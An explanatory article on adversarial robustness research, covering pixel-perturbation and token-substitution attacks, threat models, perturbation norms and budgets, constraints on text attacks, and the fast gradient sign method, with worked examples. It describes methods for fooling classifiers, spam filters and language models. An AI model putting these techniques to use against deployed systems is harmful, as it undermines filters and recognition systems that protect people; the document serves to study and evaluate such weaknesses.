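# Pixel-perturbation and token-substitution attacks in adversarial robustness research

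## What pixel perturbations and token substitutions are

Adversarial robustness research studies how machine-learning models behave when someone chooses inputs to make them fail. These inputs are called adversarial examples, and there are two standard ways to make them. A pixel perturbation changes the pixel values of an image, usually by so little that a person sees the same picture. A token substitution replaces words, or the smaller units of text that a language model processes, with others. Both methods attack a trained model while it is in use, whereas poisoning attacks corrupt the training data. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, covers both attacks on trained models and poisoning in a taxonomy that sorts attacks by the stage of a system's life and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

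Researchers differ in how broadly they define "adversarial example". In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) include any input that an attacker has intentionally designed to cause a mistake, whatever it looks like. Much of the literature uses the term more narrowly, for a slightly altered copy of an input that the model handles correctly. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still uses the narrow definition, with the example of a network that correctly labels a picture of a panda but mislabels a second picture that looks identical to the eye. The broad definition suits text better, since a reader can see every changed word.

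### Classifiers, losses and gradients

A classifier is a program that takes an input and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "spam" or "legitimate". It uses a mathematical function to compute a probability for each label, then returns the most probable one. Training sets the values of the function's adjustable numbers, called parameters. The loss measures how wrong the classifier's output is. A common choice is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. The loss is 0.01 when *p* = 0.99 and 2.3 when *p* = 0.1.

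An attacker keeps the model's parameters fixed and changes the input to raise the loss, whereas training changes the parameters to lower it. The attacker does this using the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which gives, for each input value, the rate at which the loss would change if only that value increased slightly.

A toy image has four pixels with values 0.6, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.5, where 0 is black and 1 is white. A toy classifier multiplies them by the weights 2, −2, 1 and −1 and adds the results to get a sum *s*. A sum above zero means label A, and the formula 1/(1 + e^−*s*) turns the sum into a probability for A. Here *s* is 0.4 and the probability is 0.60, so if A is correct the loss is 0.51. The gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels is −0.80, 0.80, −0.40 and 0.40, so the loss rises if the first and third pixels get darker and the second and fourth get brighter.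 Shifting each pixel by 0.1 in that direction gives 0.5, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.6. The sum drops to −0.2 and the probability of A to 0.45, so the label flips to B.

Each pixel could have gone up or down by 0.1, giving sixteen possible patterns, and only this one takes the sum below zero. Random noise of the same size would usually produce a different pattern. In a real image with thousands of pixels, the effects of random changes largely cancel out, while those of chosen changes add up. This is one reason a perturbation too faint to notice can change a label the model assigned with high confidence.

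### From images and texts to numbers

A digital image is a grid of numbers. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, which first appeared in 2013, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) worked with images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. They divided each pixel's grey level, a whole number from 0 to 255, by 255, so that an image became a list of 784 values between 0 and 1. These values come in steps of about 0.004, which is small enough for an attacker to treat the scale as continuous and round at the end.

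Text is converted in two steps. First, a program splits it into tokens. In the spam filters of the 2000s, tokens were usually words, plus a few markers for things like attached images, according to Virus Bulletin's *Blinding POPFile via a single-word attack* (2006). A modern language model has a fixed vocabulary, typically of tens of thousands of tokens, many of them fragments of words. Each token has a number that serves only as its index in that vocabulary. The model then uses the index to look up the token's embedding, a list of often hundreds or thousands of values learned in training, and all further computation starts from those values.

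The loss has a gradient with respect to the embeddings too, but an attacker who can only type text cannot follow it. Suppose that embeddings had two values, with "dull" at (−1.0, 0.2), "slow" at (−0.6, 0.3) and "calm" at (−0.1, 0.5). Following the gradient might mean raising the first value of "dull" by 0.05, but no word has the embedding (−0.95, 0.2). The attacker has to switch to "slow" or "calm" instead. The gradient describes how the loss changes only close to "dull", so it is a rough guide at best to the effect of a change that large.

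An attacker can change all of an image's pixels at once, by tiny amounts in any direction, but can only change a token by replacing it with another token. Biggio and colleagues noted that in such discrete spaces, a gradient method passes through points that correspond to no real input. They proposed picking the allowed neighbour whose change best aligns with the gradient. That helps with a single step, but the number of combinations grows very fast with the number of substitutions. With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, a ten-token sentence has about 300,000 variants that differ in one token and about 40 billion that differ in two.

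Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, call this discreteness a fundamental challenge for attacks on language models. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, still list it among the reasons why automated search does worse on language models than on image classifiers. Substitution can also change a text's meaning. If "calm" replaces "dull" in a negative film review, the review may no longer be negative, and a classifier that changes its label would then be correct.

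### Goals, access and the count

An untargeted attack succeeds when the model gives any wrong label. A targeted attack succeeds only when the model gives the specific wrong label the attacker chose in advance. If the attacker wants a picture of a cat labelled "dog", for example, the label "fox" counts as a failure. Sometimes only one kind of error matters. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defences, gives the example of malware detection, where the concern is malicious programs being classified as harmless and the opposite error may not matter. A language model returns text instead of a label, so the target can be a phrase, and the attack succeeds if the model produces it.

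Attackers differ in how much access they have to the model. A white-box attacker knows the whole model, including its parameters, and can compute gradients directly. A black-box attacker sees only the model's outputs, which may be probabilities or just the winning label, and may have a limited number of queries. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of the field, points out that even a black-box attacker targeting an image classifier knows what task it performs and that its inputs are pixels. A black-box attacker can also train a substitute model, compute the attack on that, and try the result on the real target. This works often enough to be a practical concern. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), summarizing the earliest results on deep networks, reports that the same adversarial example often fooled classifiers with different designs or different training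 data. A model that withstands every white-box attack also withstands every black-box attack, but the reverse does not hold.

Two figures summarize most results. Suppose a model classifies 90 of 100 test inputs correctly before an untargeted attack and 55 correctly after it.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before the attack | 90 of 100 | 90% |
| Robust accuracy | 55 of 100 | 55% |
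| Attack success rate, over inputs the model first got right | 35 of 90 | 39% |
| Error rate after the attack | 45 of 100 | 45% |

The last two rows are easy to confuse. Ten of the 45 errors existed before the attack, and Carlini and colleagues note in their 2019 guide that papers differ on whether an adversarial example must start from an input the model got right. If the attack had been targeted and only 9 of the 35 flipped inputs had been given the chosen label, its success rate would be 10% for the same model and images.

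Robust accuracy also depends on the attack used to measure it. The 55% is the accuracy under one attack, and a better attack could lower it. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) describes any such figure as a tractable surrogate for the true worst case, informative only to the extent that the attack would have found adversarial examples if they existed.

### Where the attacks came from

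Spam filters were the first targets. Biggio and Roli date the field to 2004, when several people showed how to get spam past filters that had learned from examples. These filters give each word a weight, positive if typical of spam and negative if typical of legitimate mail, and block a message when the weights total more than a threshold. If a message scores 3 and the threshold is 0, adding four words that each weigh −0.8 lowers the score to −0.2 and gets the message through.

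In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) tested word-level attacks on a spam filter, using a mailing-list archive with 481 spam messages and assuming the spammer knew the filter completely. The filter missed 94 spam messages before the attack and all 481 when the spammer could add up to 20 words to each. In a second test, the spammer could only replace up to 20 words per message with synonyms from a lexical database, to keep the sales pitch intact, and the filter missed 408. This second attack is much like the word substitution researchers still use. Dalvi and colleagues also built a filter to anticipate the spammer's strategy, which cut the misses to 93 in the first test and 164 in the second, though they knew exactly which strategy to expect when they built it.

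For some years afterwards, many researchers hoped that more complex, non-linear classifiers would resist attacks better. Biggio and Roli quote a 2013 study of a detector for malicious PDF files in which the most aggressive attack its designers could conceive succeeded on 0.025% of the files. But that attack was of a kind suited to simple linear filters. Biggio and colleagues had the attacker follow the gradient of the non-linear classifier itself, and found that such classifiers could be evaded too. They tested the attack on handwritten digits, altering an image of a "3" until the classifier labelled it a "7", and on PDF detectors, where the attacker could insert keywords but not remove them without breaking the file. Five to ten insertions were almost always enough to evade a linear detector. An attacker who had never seen the detector's parameters, and trained a substitute on 100 sample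 files, did only slightly worse.

In the same year, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) also arrived at gradient-based attacks, and gave adversarial examples their name, in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. To understand what deep image-recognition networks had learned, they searched for the smallest change to an image that would alter the network's label for it. The changes they found were almost imperceptible, although by Biggio and Roli's account they had expected to see the background or the object's shape change. In one comparison, tiny crafted changes reduced a network's accuracy to 0%, while much heavier random noise left it at 51%. The 0% is partly due to the method, which keeps searching until the label changes, so the surprising result was how small the changes were.

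### Worst cases and real adversaries

The two discoveries of 2013 started from different questions, and evaluators still use the attacks for two purposes. One is to estimate a model's worst-case behaviour, whether or not anyone would attack it. The other is to imitate a real adversary and see whether they would succeed. In the 2019 guide, Carlini and colleagues add a third purpose, measuring how far machine perception still is from human perception, but in practice this requires the same sort of test as the first.

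Random testing rarely finds worst cases. If a system fails on one in a billion inputs, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of hitting a failure, so the system will almost certainly look the same as one that never fails. An attack searches for the failure directly. Pixel perturbations suit this search well because the evaluator can specify exactly which changes are allowed and use the gradient to guide the search. A developer might want to test a self-driving car's vision this way even if they don't think anyone is trying to cause a crash. For this purpose, it makes sense to give the attacker white-box access and unlimited time, even if both are unrealistic.

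An attack that reveals a filter's worst case may not be one that a real adversary would use. Graham-Cumming (2006), in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, recalls two attacks on the spam filter POPFile, presented at a conference in 2004. The first added random words to a spam message, and 0.04% of the altered messages were delivered. The second used a hidden remote image to report which messages had arrived and, after 10,000 messages to a single user, found a small set of words that would get spam through. This result shows that the filter can be beaten, but it is close to worthless as a forecast of what spammers would do. Graham-Cumming judged the method impractical because users can stop it by switching off remote images. Attackers also need fewer added words when they can test messages against the filter. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek needed up to 150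 words to get half of the blocked spam past a filter that they could not query, and 30 when they could send it test messages.

The purpose of an attack also affects how much it should change the input. Someone measuring a model's sensitivity wants the smallest change that flips the label, but a criminal has no reason to stop there. Biggio and colleagues observe that moving the detection threshold slightly is enough to stop an input that barely crosses it, so a sensible attacker will make the largest change available to try to cause a confident error.

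A real attacker may not care whether the changes are visible. Gilmer and colleagues describe a pirate who streams a pay-per-view boxing match and has to get past an automatic copyright detector. The viewers want the pirate to succeed and will tolerate cropping or a thick border as long as they can watch the fight. A detector could score perfectly against imperceptible pixel changes and still miss the cropped stream. A bad score is harder to dismiss. In the 2019 guide, Carlini and colleagues say that a model that fails against small perturbations will almost certainly also fail under more realistic assumptions about the attacker. The pixel test doesn't measure whether anyone would bother to exploit the failure, which depends on what they could gain and what easier options they have.

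## Deciding what the attacker may change

An evaluator first has to decide which changes to allow. An attacker with no limits could replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog, and a model that changed its label would be right. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, give two reasons for setting limits. Some limits reflect constraints on real attackers, such as the need to escape notice. Limits also keep the test informative, because an attacker without any can get past almost every defence. They note that attacks on chat models usually have no such limits.

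The permitted changes are part of the threat model, which also states the attacker's goal and knowledge. Carlini and colleagues argue that even researchers with no interest in security need a threat model, because without one a claim of robustness is either impossible or trivial to refute.

### Norms and budgets

For images, the usual limit is a number that measures the size of the whole perturbation. A norm is a rule for computing that number. If δ₁, δ₂, … δₙ are the changes to an image's *n* values, the three common norms are:

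- L0 = the number of changes that are not zero
- L2 = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²)
- L∞ = the largest change, ignoring its sign

In the four-pixel example, the attacker changed every pixel's value by 0.1. That perturbation has an L0 of 4, an L2 of 0.2 and an L∞ of 0.1. Changing only the first pixel, by 0.2, gives an L0 of 1, an L2 of 0.2 and an L∞ of 0.2. Both perturbations have the same L2 norm, but an L∞ limit of 0.1 permits only the first and an L0 limit of 1 permits only the second.

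The budget, ε, is the largest perturbation size allowed. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers, uses budgets that were customary in earlier papers. They are 8/255 in L∞ and 0.5 in L2 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small colour photographs, and 4/255 in L∞ for the larger photographs of ImageNet. A much-studied defence for the handwritten digits of MNIST uses a far larger L∞ budget of 0.3, because the digits are almost pure black and white and stay legible under heavy grey noise.

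A CIFAR image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values. If an attacker changes every value by the full 8/255, the L2 length of the perturbation is √3,072 × 8/255, or about 1.74, which is three and a half times the customary L2 budget.

| Images | Values per image | L∞ budget | L2 length if every value moves by the full budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 0.3 | 8.40 |
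| CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | 3,072 | 8/255 (0.031) | 1.74 |
| ImageNet, at 224 × 224 pixels | 150,528 | 4/255 (0.016) | 6.09 |

The L2 budget is stricter than the L∞ budget for some changes and looser for others. An attacker who spreads an L2 budget of 0.5 evenly over a CIFAR image can move each value by only 0.009, or about 2/255. With the same budget, the attacker could move 254 values by 8/255 each, or a single value by 0.5, which is about sixteen times what an L∞ budget of 8/255 allows. Readers therefore can't tell which test was harder from a robust accuracy of 60% under one budget and 70% under the other.

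What the attacker may change also depends on the budget that a defence's developers claim it can withstand. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a defence claimed to be robust to changes with an L2 size of up to 1.5. Defeating it with L∞ changes below 0.1 reveals something useful about the model but does not refute that claim, because an L∞ change of 0.1 to a CIFAR image can have an L2 size of 5.5.

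An evaluator can also set no budget and report the size of the smallest change that succeeds on each input. Suppose the smallest changes that flip the labels of three images have L∞ sizes of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.09. At a budget of 8/255 (about 0.03), two of the three labels flip, so robust accuracy is 33%. The average size is 0.04, which makes the model look safe at that budget, but the average is that high only because of the third image. This is a reason to report the median or the full distribution of sizes.

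L∞ became the favourite norm for reasons to do with labels. An evaluator needs the right label for every altered image but cannot ask a person about each one, so the evaluator assumes that the original label still holds if the change is within the norm's budget. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, a talk on adversarial examples, compared norms on this basis using the MNIST digits. One image of a 3 and one of a 7 differed in only 63 of their 784 pixels and had an L2 distance of 4.86. A 7 and a 9 were just 3.21 apart. Noise that moves every pixel by 0.3 has an L2 length of 8.4 and leaves a digit readable, so an L2 budget large enough to include the noise would also let the attacker swap one digit for another. Under L∞, both pairs of digits are about 1.0 apart, well outside a budget of 0.3. The argument depends partly on the dataset, since two different digits almost always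 have some pixel that is black in one and white in the other, while two foggy photographs might not. Goodfellow also conceded that L0 and L1, the sum of the absolute changes, can do better than L∞ in other examples.

### When size and appearance disagree

A perturbation budget can preserve the label without making the change invisible, although many papers treat label preservation and invisibility as the same thing. Norms are a poor guide to what people see, because people can notice some changes with a small norm and miss others with a large one.

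Some changes are hard to see but large in any of these norms. Gilmer and colleagues give the example of shifting an image sideways by one pixel. In a pattern of thin black and white stripes, the shift turns every black pixel white and every white pixel black, which is the largest change possible. The effect is less extreme in real photographs but can still be large. In *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) measured the changes in two 32 × 32 photographs that other researchers had slightly rotated or shifted. The dog and the horse were still recognizable, but a network classified the dog as a cat and the horse as a truck. At least 3,010 of the 3,072 values had changed in each photograph, and the L2 distance was at least 15.83, more than thirty times the customary budget.

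Changing colours has the same effect. In *Functional Adversarial Attacks*, Laidlaw and Feizi (2019) had the attacker apply one function to every pixel, so that pixels of the same colour still matched afterwards. Darkening a whole photograph by a tenth moves a white pixel by 0.1, three times the L∞ budget for CIFAR, but keeps the edges and shading that viewers rely on. Their recolouring attack cut the accuracy of an undefended CIFAR-10 network to 3.0%.

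Two changes of equal L2 length can look completely different. Shifting every pixel value in a CIFAR image by 8/255 adds a faint grain and has an L2 length of 1.74. Turning one black pixel white adds a bright dot and has an L2 length of √3, or 1.73. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a set of images by the vision researchers Wang and Bovik that are all equally far from one original in L2. Some are hard to tell from the original, and others are obviously damaged.

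Sharif and colleagues tested how badly a distance limit can fail to keep images recognisable to people. They divided 399 people into three groups and asked them to label 25 small images each, either digits or photographs of objects. The first group saw unaltered images. The second saw images altered to fool a neural network, and the third saw images altered by about the same distance but with the aim of fooling people too. For the digits, a member of the team made the third set by hand in a photo editor. For the photographs, an algorithm searched for changes that gave a low score for visual similarity.

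| Norm and images | Size of the change | Correct on unaltered images | Correct when the change targets only the network | Correct when it targets people too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0, MNIST | 4% to 5% of pixels | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2, CIFAR-10 | 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L∞, CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The digit result is the most damaging, because editing about 35 pixels was enough to turn one digit into another, and earlier attacks had used similar L0 distances. The photograph results are harder to apply to present tests, because the study used an L2 distance of 6, twelve times today's customary 0.5, and an L∞ distance of 0.1, about three times the customary 8/255. Sharif and colleagues acknowledge that fooling people may be impossible at lower thresholds. Their study gives good reason to check a budget with human viewers before raising it, but it doesn't show that perturbations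 within today's budgets change what people see in a CIFAR image.

A different value of *p* won't solve the problem either. All these norms belong to one family, (|δ₁|^*p* + … + |δₙ|^*p*)^(1/*p*), with L0 and L∞ as its extremes. In *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019) tested the whole family at once. Participants pressed a key to strengthen a perturbation until they could just see a difference from the original. One perturbation changed 288 values scattered over a photograph of a cat, and another changed 288 values around the cat's eyes. For any *p*, two such perturbations of equal strength have the same norm, so if some norm matched human vision, people would notice both at the same strength. The median participant noticed the scattered change at 62 steps out of 255 and the change around the eyes at 37. The analysis used 42 of the 68 people recruited,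 after the researchers dropped those who failed attention checks. Participants had also seen the original, which a person checking real inputs often hasn't.

Sen and colleagues also surveyed 32 highly cited attack papers. Of the 27 that used these norms, half did so because other papers had, and a fifth assumed without evidence that the norms match perception. Alternatives also have problems. One is structural similarity, a measure of image quality with a maximum score of 1. In the comparison by Sharif and colleagues, one of the slightly rotated photographs scored only 0.36, while a portrait with another actor's face swapped in scored 0.95. Work on the choice of norm continues, for example in *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary Lp Norms in Adversarial Attacks* (2026).

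### Limits for text

Readers can see every changed word, so evaluators of text classifiers limit properties other than visibility. The simplest limit is on the number of words changed. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) let its attack change at most 20% of the words in a film review. In a second task, where a model judges whether one sentence follows from another, the attack could change up to 25% of the words in the second sentence. Reviews had at most 100 words, so the attack could change up to 20 of them, but it could change only two words in a second sentence of average length, which was nine words.

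A limit on the number of replaced words doesn't restrict which words may replace which. To do that, the attack looked up a word's eight nearest neighbours in an embedding space and dropped any more than 0.5 away. In the toy embeddings of the first section, "slow" is 0.41 away from "dull" and would be kept, while "calm" is 0.95 away and would be dropped. Ordinary embeddings often place opposites such as "good" and "bad" close together because they appear in similar sentences, so Alzantot and colleagues used a version that other researchers had adjusted to pull synonyms together and push opposites apart. A language model then ranked the remaining candidates by how well they fitted the surrounding words, and the attack kept the best four.

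Other attacks measure similarity by cosine, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. They can compare embeddings of single words or whole sentences. To limit grammar errors, an attack can run a checker such as LanguageTool on the original and changed text and reject any change that adds errors. An attack can also reject words to which a language model assigns too low a probability in their context. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (Morris, 2020) allowed the logarithm of a word's probability to fall by less than 2.0, so a replacement had to be at least about one-seventh as likely as the original.

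Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, sort limits on an attacker's changes into four kinds, using the line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" as an example. Changing "summer's" to "winter's" breaks a limit on meaning, and changing "compare" to "compares" breaks one on grammar. Scattered misspellings break a limit on overlap, the share of characters that must stay the same. "Am I gonna compare thee" keeps the meaning but breaks a limit on suspicion, because a reader would suspect that someone had altered the text. Which limits make sense depends on the task. Replacing "why" with "wherefore" preserves meaning, but if the classifier is meant to tell modern from early modern English, the correct label may change.

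Similarity thresholds can greatly affect an attack's success rate. TextFooler, a widely used word-substitution attack, accepted replacement words with a cosine similarity to the original as low as 0.5. Because human raters often disagreed that the altered texts kept their meaning, Morris and colleagues raised the minimum to 0.9 for words and 0.98 for sentences and added a grammar check. With the same search procedure, the success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%. The success rate alone therefore doesn't show whether an attack is good at finding weaknesses or has loose constraints.

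A similarity limit that relies on a model can fail when the model makes a mistake. Morris changed the sentence "Two men are sitting down" to "Two women are standing down". The sentence encoder used to check that the meaning was preserved gave the pair a cosine similarity of 0.93, high enough to count as valid. The classifier under attack correctly changed its answer, but the usual scoring would have recorded this as an error. In tests on nine classifiers, attacks that the encoder approved were found over twice as often as cases in which the encoder could be fooled, so most reported successes may well be real. Pixel norms do not have this defect because they are calculated directly from the pixel values, but the largest difference between two images' values may be a poor measure of how different they look.

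Researchers still measure text attacks by how many words they change and how similar the result is to the original. Singh (2026), in *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text*, reports that a new word-substitution attack changes just under twice as many words as two other methods and produces text slightly less similar to the original.

### Starting from the attacker

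Norms and word counts describe a change but not who would make it. Gilmer and colleagues found that well over fifty papers on defences assumed the same rules: the attacker receives a random test image and may change it within a small norm limit. They then asked which real attackers face those rules. To answer this, they described an attack as a game between an attacker and a defender, and sorted such games by the attacker's goal, knowledge and permitted actions, and by the order of play.

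They use the usual categories, with goals either targeted or untargeted and knowledge either white-box or black-box. They also add a useful check on the goal. If the attacker can get what they want without causing any labelling error, the game probably leaves out the real security problem.

Researchers pay too little attention to whether the attacker or the defender moves first. If the attacker has to commit to a method first, the defender can collect examples of its output and train a model to recognize them. If the defender goes first, the model has to withstand whatever the attacker thinks of next. Several papers proposed detectors that spotted adversarial examples by their statistical traces, and Carlini and Wagner later defeated them with new attacks designed to evade them. Gilmer and colleagues think that some of this dispute came from researchers not specifying who moved first. A detector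 that fails against an attacker who has studied it might still be useful against earlier attacks. In spam filtering, both sides keep adjusting to each other indefinitely.

The permitted actions fall into five groups, which differ in whether the attacker must start from a given input and in what the result must look like.

With an *indistinguishable perturbation*, the attacker receives an input and must return a version that a person can't distinguish from the original. This is the closest match to the small-norm rules.

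A *content-preserving perturbation* also starts from a given input, but the attacker may change it as obviously as they like, provided the content survives. The pirate with the boxing match works under this rule. So does someone who wants to post intimate pictures of a particular person past a site's filter, because the victim has to remain recognizable, though here the viewers are neutral rather than on the attacker's side.

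A *non-suspicious input* can be anything that looks or sounds genuine. For example, an attacker might hide a command to a voice assistant in a television advertisement, but this only makes sense if somebody is in the room to become suspicious and the device doesn't announce what it is about to do. A stronger example is a person on a banned list who tries to pass a face-recognition camera while guards watch the entrance. That person can wear any disguise that looks like a normal uncovered face, even one that doesn't resemble their own.

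A *content-constrained input* must carry some payload, but the attacker can build the input from scratch. For example, spammers have long put advertisements into images, distorting the text or setting it on a busy background to keep software from reading it. The result doesn't have to resemble an original image. Malware is also content-constrained, since the program must still do its damage but its code can change in many ways.

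The last group, *unconstrained input*, has no such requirements. A thief trying to get past a stolen phone's face recognition can hold up a mask, a photograph or anything else, and no one is watching. The thief still has to get the object in front of a camera, but Gilmer and colleagues treat such physical obstacles separately.

These groups get looser roughly in order, but they aren't nested. The pirate's cropped video would pass the second test and fail the third.

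### Stop signs and the missing case

Many papers justify studying small perturbations by warning that someone could alter a stop sign so that self-driving cars fail to recognize it. Gilmer and colleagues reply that a person who wants to cause a crash can knock the sign over or put a bag over it. This takes no expertise and works in any light, from any angle, and against every model. Signs also fall over in the wind, so a car that depends on seeing each one is unsafe even if nobody attacks it. Carlini and colleagues also question the motive, since it is hard to see who would profit.

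The argument is a strong objection to the claim that the change must be tiny, but a weaker reason to ignore altered signs altogether. Human drivers and road crews will notice a missing sign and report it, whereas a sign with a few odd stickers might stay up for months and affect only automated cars. Gilmer and colleagues accept that subtlety can help an attacker avoid detection or deny responsibility. But stickers that pass for ordinary vandalism would serve both purposes, and they far exceed a budget of 4/255. If such an attacker exists, requiring the change to be non-suspicious fits better than requiring it to be indistinguishable.

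Other popular examples have the same problem. A driver who wants to avoid speeding fines could craft a number plate that software misreads, but a person may review the photograph, so a better choice is mud or a reflective spray that also keeps the reviewer from reading the plate. Gilmer and colleagues found no compelling case of a real product or service in which an attacker needed the changed input to be indistinguishable from the original.

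A 2018 search by five researchers found no case in which an attacker needs the change to be imperceptible, though they say one may yet turn up. Such a case would require someone who has the original and compares the two versions closely, and an attacker who can't choose a different original. Both conditions are unusual, because a guard or moderator normally sees only what the attacker submits, and a spammer whose first picture fails can try another.

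An attacker may not need to change anything. In what Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack, the attacker submits ordinary inputs and waits for the model to get one wrong. On a 2021 version of Croce and colleagues' leaderboard, the top CIFAR-10 model classified 92.23% of unaltered images correctly and about 66.6% under attack. An attacker free to submit any image would therefore expect an error about once in every thirteen unaltered images. Many defences lower accuracy on unaltered inputs, which helps this attacker.

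Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's authors, disagreed with the others about how much weight to give this. Ordinary errors are scattered and hard to predict, while an attacker can produce adversarial ones on demand, repeat them and often reuse them on other models. Goodfellow would choose between models by estimating how often inputs will come from an attacker. Suppose one model has 95% accuracy on ordinary inputs and 0% under attack, and another has 90% and 50%. The second makes fewer errors overall once more than about 9% of inputs come from attackers. For one published defence, the break-even point was 7.1%. Both positions require the evaluator to describe conditions outside the test, which a norm budget alone doesn't.

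The same paper also reports a small experiment with different rules. It used the MNIST defence trained for L∞ changes of up to 0.3, which had survived many attempts to break it within that budget. When the attack could alter only background pixels, but by any amount, robust accuracy fell to 0%, even though the digit remained intact and readable. Drawing a line across the image at a random angle also worked, after a median of six tries, and required no knowledge of the model.

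### The case for small budgets

Goodfellow also helped write the 2019 guide, which defends small-norm tests while granting that they match real threats poorly. Carlini and colleagues value these tests for their precision. Two laboratories can agree on whether a perturbation is within 8/255, and a later attack can disprove a claim of robustness. Researchers cannot be as certain about whether a change "preserves the content." Croce and colleagues call robustness to small norms necessary but not sufficient.

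Resistance to tiny changes is necessary for safety against an attacker who may make any content-preserving change, because that attacker may also make tiny ones. This argument is strongest for an attacker who uploads a digital file and can set each pixel exactly. It is weaker for the thief with the mask, because the camera, the lighting and the angle may wipe out a change of a few steps in brightness. It also assumes that the attacker can find the change, which may take access to the model or many queries. So a failure under the small-norm rules is strong evidence of a weakness, but whether a particular attacker can exploit it needs a separate argument.

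The more serious problem has been that the L∞ test is not sufficient. According to Gilmer and colleagues, the researchers who introduced it meant it as a toy problem and hoped that solutions would carry over to harder ones. But the best solutions optimized the test score directly, and they did not seem to carry over. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) similarly argues that no single, easily defined type of change is likely to cover what a deployed model will meet.

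Small perturbations are also worth studying for reasons unrelated to attackers. Croce and colleagues list research in which robust training made models easier to interpret, helped them adapt to new tasks or stabilized the training of image generators. Gilmer and colleagues do not object to such work and would like more papers to be framed this way. An error that only an optimization procedure can find may still reveal what a network has failed to learn. For these purposes, a small, exact perturbation budget is a sensible choice, and the evaluator does not need a hypothetical attacker to justify it.

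If a test does claim to be about security, its rules for what the attacker may change should be based on the system being tested. The table applies the taxonomy to four of the systems above.

| System | Attacker's goal | What the attacker may submit | Knowledge and order of play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright detector for live video | Any result except a match | The given broadcast, with any change that leaves it watchable | Few queries, since the site can ban accounts; the site can update the detector after each attack |
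| Email spam filter | The label "legitimate" | Any text or image that delivers the advertisement | Test messages to the attacker's own accounts; both sides adapt repeatedly |
| Face recognition on a stolen phone | A match with the owner | Any object the thief can put in front of the camera | The defender moves first; few attempts on the stolen phone, but unlimited practice on another of the same model |
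| Voice assistant in a home | One specific command | Sound that seems innocent if someone is listening, otherwise any sound | The defender moves first; unlimited practice on the attacker's own device |

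## Computing pixel perturbations

Once an evaluator has set the limits, finding a perturbation is an optimization problem, which researchers pose in two ways. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024), a comparison of attack programs, calls these fixed-budget and minimum-norm attacks. A fixed-budget attack looks for the change δ, with norm at most ε, that raises the loss most. A minimum-norm attack looks for the smallest δ that changes the predicted label. In both, the perturbed pixel values must stay between black and white.

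### One step along the gradient

The simplest fixed-budget attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* introduced:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L)

Here x is the image and ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to its pixel values. The sign function replaces each entry of the gradient with +1 or −1, so every pixel value moves by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss. The attack on the four-pixel image in the first section was FGSM with ε = 0.1. To aim for a particular wrong label, the attacker computes the loss for that label instead and subtracts the step.

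A linear classifier shows why this works. Suppose a classifier multiplies each of the 3,072 values of a CIFAR image by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01 and sums the results into a score. With a budget of 8/255, changing one value can move the score by 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.00031. FGSM chooses the sign of each change so that all 3,072 contributions add up, which moves the score by 0.96. If the signs are random, most contributions cancel and the score typically moves by √3,072 × 0.00031, or 0.017. FGSM is therefore √3,072, or about 55, times as effective as random noise. For a 224 × 224 colour photograph the factor is 388, so the attacker's advantage over noise grows with image size.

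FGSM ignores the gradient's magnitude at each pixel because, under an L∞ budget, moving one pixel less than the maximum does not allow another to move more. Magnitude matters under an L2 budget, so the attacker divides the gradient by its L2 length and multiplies by ε, which moves the most influential pixels furthest.

In the paper that introduced FGSM, the attack with ε = 0.25 made one deep network misclassify 89.4% of MNIST digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in the wrong labels. The paper took such results as evidence that deep networks behave almost linearly. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) disputes this. Many networks are made of pieces that are each exactly linear, and it found that a line in the FGSM direction crosses significantly more pieces than a line in a random direction. But a network's output can change slope many times along a line and still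 be nearly linear overall. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) followed the straight line from an image to an adversarial example and found that the target label's score rose almost linearly, with a correlation above 0.9. Its examples came from Carlini and Wagner's own attack, so the two results don't directly conflict.

FGSM needs only one gradient, so it is useful for quick checks and for producing examples in bulk, but even that can be too slow for some uses. In *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction*, Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2026) predict the gradient from values inside the model instead of computing it. This produced 532% more successful attacks per second, although each attempt was less likely to succeed. They tested it on the embeddings of language models, not on images.

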